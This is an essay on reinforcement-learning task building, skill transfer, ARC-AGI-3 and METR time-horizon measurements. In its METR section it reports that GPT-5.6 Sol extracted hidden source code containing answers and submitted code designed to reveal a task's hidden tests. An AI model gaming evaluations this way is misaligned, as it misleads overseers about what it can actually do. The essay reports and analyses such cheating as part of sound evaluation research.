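Automatic task building has gone furthest in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 30,000 repositories. Filters kept those that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The software ran the tests with and without the human fix, and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing. This left 21,336 tasks, just under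 5% of the original pull requests.

SWE-smith gets more tasks out of each repository by adding bugs to working code. A model inserts a subtle error, or a simple program reverses a condition or deletes a loop. Any change that breaks an existing test becomes a task. Kourabi and Patel think the leading companies probably combine the two methods.

These methods produce plenty of tasks, but the tasks can be too easy. Erdil said in the 2026 discussion that reusing the tests from public repositories had worked a year earlier but no longer did, because models had become good at following precise instructions. The tasks that models can still learn from leave part of the problem for them to work out, and useful graders for those tasks are harder to generate.

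Self-play avoids the difficulty problem. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself always faces an equal opponent, so it wins about half its games, which is where the learning signal is strongest. The rules decide who won, so nobody has to build a grader. But Besiroglu and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, trained on more compute than GPT-3 and could only play Go. Something similar could work for software, with one copy of a model planting bugs, another repairing them and the existing tests checking the repairs, but most office work has no comparable tests.

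In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so a model can't get credit for a false proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical writing. Mistranslations do little harm, because the result is usually still a statement that the model can try to prove or disprove. In law or accounting, a task that misstated what the client wanted would teach the model to do the wrong job.

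Some start-ups have models write the rubrics for such work. Kourabi and Patel think this has a lot of potential, although in January 2026 AI companies still mostly used rubrics written by people. A model that writes its own criteria will tend to leave out whatever it already overlooks, and training on those criteria won't correct the omission.

Redwood Research doubted in 2025 that AI would soon build good environments mostly by itself. It guessed that this would require models that complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time, which it expected in about three years. Models already often finish day-long software tasks, so that point may come sooner, though their success rate may still be below 80%. ChinaTalk remarked in November 2026 that once a skill, such as making slides, is common among models, a developer might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra create the environment for it instead of buying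 one. That helps companies that are catching up more than the company whose model has to learn something no model can do yet.

If building tasks were free, the economy-wide bill would fall only from $5.4 billion to $3.8 billion, because most of it is compute. The bigger benefit would be not having to manage thousands of contractors. But AI-built tasks would be worth using only if they came close to the quality of human-built ones, since a bad task can use as much compute as a good one.

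## Does skill learned on a narrow set of tasks carry over to others?

The number of RL tasks needed to cover the economy depends mostly on how far skills transfer from one kind of work to another. Suppose a model needs $n$ tasks to learn one occupation, and transfer then saves it a share $\tau$ of the tasks for each further occupation. The total for $K$ occupations is

$$n\,[1 + (K-1)(1-\tau)]$$

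With 800 occupations and 2,000 tasks each, a model that transfers nothing must train on 1.6 million tasks. If transfer saves 90% of the tasks in each occupation after the first, the total falls to about 162,000, and if it saves 99%, to about 18,000. At 99%, a few well-covered areas such as coding and mathematics would supply most of the skill, and the narrowness of today's data would hardly matter. Real transfer is too uneven for a single value of $\tau$, but experiments give some idea of where it is strong or weak.

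### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever gave a widely discussed explanation of why transfer matters. Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

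Sutskever said developers never had to choose their pretraining data because they used everything. For reinforcement learning, someone has to decide which environments to build. He suspects that teams unintentionally take ideas from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to do well. If skill doesn't spread far beyond the training tasks, the resulting model will score well on those benchmarks but do mediocre work.

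Sutskever compared this to two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

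A good result after 100 hours of practice is much stronger evidence of a student's general ability than the same result after 10,000 hours, but the comparison doesn't imply that practice does any harm. Sutskever offered no measurements, and his knowledge of other companies' RL teams was secondhand. His explanation also requires both weak transfer and training tasks chosen to resemble benchmarks. If transfer were strong, choosing such tasks would do little damage.

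### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested transfer directly by training models mainly on mathematics and measuring them on other subjects. They used RL to train two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion), on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second copy of Qwen3 on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Then they ran 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

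| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, maths RL | Qwen, maths and code RL | Gemma before | Gemma, maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
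| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Mathematics training improved Qwen on 8 of the 14 other benchmarks and Gemma on only 4. On 8 of the 14, it raised one model's score and lowered the other's. One likely reason is that Gemma had already been through post-training, while Qwen was a base model. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore come from learning the basics of answering questions. Its jump on CoQA, where the answer is in a passage given to the model, probably isn't a gain in reading ability.

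The coding problems provide the best evidence of transfer in this experiment. Adding them raised Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 33.1% to 46.2%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Adding the coding problems didn't improve tool use or instruction following.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose far more than with RL, to 63.0%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. Some other scores fell to zero, which probably means the grader couldn't read the answers. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that mathematics-only RL damaged other skills less than fine-tuning did, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired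 Reward Shaping* (2026) found that mathematics RL maintained or slightly raised scores on coding and general reasoning in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Transfer also depends on its direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics, and training on other subjects partly improved its science. Logic and puzzle scores barely moved unless the model trained on logic or puzzles.

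*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, offers the explanation that RL in mathematics, code and science mostly draws out knowledge the model already has, because pretraining text contains a great deal of those subjects. Text contains much less abstract logic, so there is less to draw out. If this is right, transfer is weakest for the skills that pretraining missed, where developers need it most.

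Skill carries over more dependably between closely related tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that RL on finding counterexamples to false mathematical statements improved scores on four standard mathematics benchmarks.

Training a model to look things up may transfer to other tasks better than training it to answer. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to consult a textbook while working on mathematical proofs. On a benchmark of learning from supplied material, they beat the untrained model by 4.5 percentage points at reasoning with specialist knowledge and by 1.2 points at applying a set of rules, but did worse at carrying out procedures step by step. Models trained on the same mathematics with fixed passages did worse than the untrained model on a separate test of finding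 information.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A model that appears to gain a skill may have had it all along and rarely used it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is what happens in RL. They gave models repeated attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models often caught up and overtook them with many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, and that distillation from a stronger model can raise that limit.

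The two measures can give opposite results because even a low pass rate makes success likely over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time. It scores 1% with one attempt and almost 100% with 1,024. If RL then raises the pass rate to 50% on nine of those problems and lowers it to zero on the tenth, the score with one attempt rises to 45%, but the score with 1,024 attempts falls to 90%.

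Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they repeated the test on Qwen.

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Maths RL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Maths RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| BoxNet (a planning puzzle) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

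A model can score well by guessing if it gets 1,024 attempts at each problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that the comparison between RL-trained and base models can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer. They also cite a team that trained for longer and found that the model could solve a wider range of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the base model.

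Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the RL-trained model used 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the RL-trained model used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one coding question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 RL attempts used binary search, which is much faster. But this doesn't show that these strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

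Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem $x$, the probability of using strategy $z$ on a different problem $x'$ becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x') \left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies evenly, and training on $x$ raises one of them to 90%. With $c = 0.5$, the model will use that strategy 75% of the time on $x'$. That helps if $x'$ needs the favoured strategy, but if it needs the other one, the model now picks the right strategy only 25% of the time instead of 50%. The same mechanism can therefore produce transfer on one benchmark and forgetting on another, as in the experiment. It is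 a simplified theory that fits the general pattern and doesn't predict individual scores.

A model can produce new results despite its base model's limit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. But a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 tries is of little use when nothing can check the attempts.

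### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which looks like transfer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists recent models' scores on three reasoning tests. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. Among the 37 models with scores on both puzzle tests, the rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order. Among the 19 with scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, it is 0.89, although ARC Prize didn't test all of those models under the same conditions.

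Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another, even when both tests come from the same organisation and should agree more than tests of unrelated skills. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, under the same standard conditions, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Argon scored 49.8%.

A correlation between skills across models also doesn't show that training on one skill improves another. A company with more compute, more text and a larger data team tends to improve its models at everything at once. Cheng and colleagues changed only the training data, and their models got better at mathematics while getting worse at following instructions. The correlation is useful for guessing how a new model will do on familiar kinds of tests, as long as developers keep collecting data for all of them.

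Rankings are also less consistent among the best models. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a software engineering benchmark with 69.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2%). But on a benchmark of business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9% and Astra trailed at 41.4%.

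Robot control gives a more direct hint that skills transfer in frontier models. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model also improved at robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on. Strong transfer would produce this result, but Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how closely the training resembled those tasks.

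### ARC-AGI-3, a test on unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its tests to need as little prior knowledge as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games in which the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Human testers solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

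The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 100 actions to finish a level that took a person 10 scores 1% on that level. The four frontier models that ARC Prize tested in March 2026 scored between 0.00% and 0.37%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

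On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tests some models with an adapter that keeps their earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by making the same two changes, so part of the early gap between models and people came from models losing their earlier reasoning. These changes don't explain the rise in scores on the standard setup, which doesn't include them.

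ARC Prize argues that models can't have memorised the answers to ARC-AGI-3 because it keeps the test games hidden. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model built its own shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When the test came out, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

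But hiding the test games doesn't stop a company from building thousands of similar ones and training on them. That would be the kind of task selection Sutskever described, and the companies don't say whether they did it. The foundation's report on its previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), linked frontier models' reasoning performance to how much relevant knowledge they had covered, and warned of new forms of benchmark contamination.

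Systems specialised for these games can score highly on them. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, a system from Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the two results may not be directly comparable. Earlier that year, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 hand-built software for playing one game. With it, the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

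Both explanations are probably partly right. A model that finishes hidden games in fewer moves than most people has learned something more general than a set of solutions, even if it was trained on similar games. But the skill could be limited to small games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says the result doesn't amount to general intelligence. Scores on a new kind of test are most informative before companies have had time to train models for it. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will focus on invention, in the first quarter of 2027.

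### How much practice people and models need

Sutskever called weak generalisation the most fundamental problem with current models, and Patel linked it to sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Evolution may explain much of that, Sutskever said, because human ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. It can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so efficiently, since neither existed until recently. He infers that people have a better way of learning. (He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than scientists think.)

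A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, because the model learns far more facts than any person knows and a child also learns from sight, touch and conversation.

RL shows a similar gap. Cheng and colleagues raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 14.3% to 33.1% with a training run of 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. The student in Sutskever's example, who practices for 10,000 hours, would get through 60,000 problems at 10 minutes each. Part of the difference is that a teacher can point to the line where a solution went wrong, while ordinary RL gives one score to the whole attempt. Sutskever expects developers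 to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, so that a model can learn before it finishes.

Small models can be much cheaper on a narrow problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test.

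Once trained, large models can learn quickly within a single session. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It had a vast amount of training before it played those games, just as people have a lifetime of experience.

If models could learn whole jobs this way, gaps in their training data would matter much less. Sutskever pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any occupation. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that ability. Its human testers spent about 10 minutes on each game, whereas Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company would need about six months to become productive.

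## Do benchmark trends overstate general progress?

ARC-AGI-3's games last minutes, while most paid work takes hours, days or months. The best-known measure of AI's ability to do longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes half the time. It rose from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026, and many forecasts of superhuman AI extrapolate that trend. But nearly all the tasks behind it are software problems that a program can grade, and developers train models on the same kind of problem. The trend may therefore overstate AI's progress at other work.

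### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people it hires to do the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR pays them extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's review of the original paper. People fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

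The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating. The suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families in early 2026, according to METR (2026).

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. Fitting the curve to the model's successes and failures gives $h$ and $b$. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The value of $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With $b = 1$, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 17% of 40-hour tasks.

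METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the code might do the same job much faster.

### The newest figures, and whether the task set still works

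The figures below come from METR and from writing by people who follow its results, including Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
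| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months over six years, which is a 3.3-fold rise each year. Growth has since sped up. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (about 4.3 months). Faisal, citing The Information, gives 3.6 months for the update that METR published on 20 November, which is a tenfold rise each year.

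The January suite no longer works for the strongest models. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has warned since May that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that this result adds almost no information. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

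Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the answer and submitting code built to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR counted every such attempt as a failure to get the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would put the horizon at over 270 hours, and excluding them would put it at 71 hours. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement.

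The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It makes a week-long horizon measurable again, though probably with wide error. If horizons rise tenfold a year, METR will soon need 400-hour tasks, and at $150 an hour, one person's attempt at such a task would cost $60,000.

### Few tasks, close to what developers train on

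During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to over four hours. Critics noticed that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. That range covers two doublings, so if the tasks were evenly spread, solving seven more would have doubled a model's measured horizon, and solving one more would have raised it by about 10%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated time horizon. It solved roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long and none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. If it had solved three of those six, the same rough arithmetic would put the horizon at nearly 80 minutes. One critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons, in which case the low score reflected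 a choice about training data.

METR keeps many of its tasks private, but their topics are public. Most tasks longer than a minute came from HCAST, a collection whose published description lists each task. Many are machine-learning exercises or "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden string. People have posted solutions to many such problems online. A company that wanted a longer time horizon for its models could buy hundreds of similar tasks to train on. It might also lengthen the horizon unintentionally if its teams take ideas for RL environments from benchmarks, as Sutskever suspects.

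One of the original paper's main authors made a related point in a January 2026 list of limitations for METR. Anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment, so a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than those AI companies train on to avoid overstating models' abilities, and such tasks are hard to create.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It objects that the sample of human testers is small and biased and that the tasks are artificial. METR had already acknowledged much of the second problem. In its tasks, a program judges success, the model doesn't have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences.

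### How targeted training could steepen the line

Suppose a model starts with a one-hour horizon on every kind of work. General improvements, such as more compute and better training methods, double all its horizons every seven months. The developer also trains it on tasks like those in the benchmark, so its horizon on those tasks doubles every four months instead. Other work benefits only to the extent that this extra training transfers.

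| Years later | Benchmark-like tasks | Other work, no transfer | Other work, 20% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 35 hours | 60 hours |

With 20% transfer, other work gets a fifth of the extra doublings. With no transfer, the benchmark overstates the model's horizon at other work about sixfold after two years and about fifteenfold after three. The benchmark line on METR's logarithmic chart would stay straight, so a forecaster couldn't detect the overstatement from its shape.

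The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every four months after. Training targeted at similar tasks could have caused that acceleration, but so could a general improvement, such as models learning to reason at length before answering. Both explanations predict the same trend on the benchmark but different trends on other tasks.

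### Why the trend survives most of the criticism

A few badly chosen tasks can distort one model's score, but they can't easily produce a steady rise in time horizons over seven years and more than four orders of magnitude. The slope barely changes whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. METR's author still supports the slope estimate but says the exact figure for any one model is much less reliable.

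Other people have tested whether changing the analysis changes the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the slope.

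Another check removed the shortest tasks, which came from a separate and simpler collection. Without them, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 when they were included. However, task length then explained only 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%.

These checks leave the kind of task unchanged, and changing the tasks has a larger effect. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days, about a fifth shorter, on METR's enlarged suite, although both consist mostly of software problems.

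METR also finds similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics are about as long as in software, but for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, a lag of three to four years at one doubling every seven months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A separate set of unusual machine-learning problems gives a similar doubling time of five months, with horizons almost four times as long as METR's.

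The parallel trends are good evidence that progress isn't confined to METR's particular tasks. They are weaker evidence of progress on work that no program can grade, because benchmarks in other fields usually depend on automatic grading too.

Forecasts that extrapolated the trend have more often been too low than too high. In March 2025, METR expected models to handle a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend continued, and the 50% horizon reached a week in about 20 months. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half that median within weeks. These results only cover performance on the benchmark, however, and critics mostly question what the benchmark implies about other work.

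Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and that better tasks wouldn't solve this problem. Moving from two-hour to four-hour tasks and moving from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks each count as one doubling, but nobody knows whether the two steps are equally large gains in ability. General ability could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even when the trend on METR's chart is a straight line.

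### Passing the test and doing the job

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and grades its fixes with the projects' own tests. In March 2026 METR checked whether maintainers of such projects would accept the fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 70% on the benchmark would have about 35% of its fixes accepted.

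The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because a human contributor usually revises a rejected fix and resubmits it, while the benchmark counts a single submission. Even so, it shows how much a horizon depends on who does the grading. If maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, a model would never reach 50% acceptance, so its 50% horizon would be zero. The trend would be affected less, because a constant rejection rate would lower every model's score by the same proportion.

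Companies' records of their own work are another check on benchmark trends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's curve can convert these four numbers into horizons if the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) represents the whole range. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon was doubling every five months, somewhat slower than the benchmark trend, but the October figure is about one-eighteenth of the working week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gap comes from the human baselines, since OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and METR's testers start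 without prior context.

At 80% reliability, the same calculation gives a horizon that barely changed, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. A curve through two points is unreliable, but Naam uses more of the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and gets similar horizons. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes inside Google. Naam found that horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, were 33 times longer than the OpenAI estimate and 41 times longer than the Google one.

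Researchers probably also give agents harder and vaguer work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gives this warning. The Russian article also reports that agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions and 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models.

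METR has started to test open-ended work too. In one of the new November tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made about 30 times faster. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 found a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real gain. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1%, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did roughly two to three days' worth of human work.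 That is a modest result for $10,000, but fairly close to the time horizons METR measured in the first half of the year.

### Sourbut's model of why horizons grow

A straight trend line on a chart doesn't show what causes the trend, so forecasters can't use the line alone to predict when the trend will change. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, proposes that the trend mostly reflects growth in training data, which would mean that it slows when data growth slows.

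Sourbut treats a task as a string of subtasks and assumes that longer tasks simply contain more of them. Suppose a model fails at any given subtask with probability $P$. It completes a task of $n$ subtasks only if it fails at none of them:

$$S(n) = (1 - P)^n$$

The 50% horizon $H$ is the number of subtasks at which $S$ equals one half. Solving for it gives

$$H = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.69}{P}$$

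when $P$ is small. A model that fails at 2% of subtasks has a horizon of about 34 subtasks, and one that fails at 1% has a horizon of about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so an exponentially rising horizon means an exponentially falling failure rate.

Sourbut's best guess is that the failure rate falls because the model has seen more examples of similar subtasks. Developers have increased their data exponentially, and if $P$ has fallen exponentially over the same years, the two are linked by a power law:

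$$P \propto D^{-\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \propto D^{\gamma}$$

$D$ is the amount of training data and $\gamma$ is a constant. If data grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the horizon grows by a factor of $g^{\gamma}$ and doubles every $12 \ln 2 / (\gamma \ln g)$ months.

Suppose that data has been growing 10-fold a year and the horizon 8-fold, so that $\gamma = \ln 8 / \ln 10 \approx 0.9$. Developers can generate more practice data for reinforcement learning by spending more compute on it, and Sourbut estimates that this data is growing perhaps 10-fold a year. He expects that growth to slow in two steps. Once generating the data takes up a large share of developers' compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute, about fourfold a year. After companies have bought most of the available chips, growth falls to the pace of hardware improvement, about 1.5-fold a year.

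| Growth in data per year | Growth in horizon per year | Doubling time | Time from a 40-hour horizon to a 167-hour one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 14 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 23 months | 47 months |

METR counts 167 hours as a month of work. The trend continues in the last row, but a step that would take eight months at the current pace takes almost four years.

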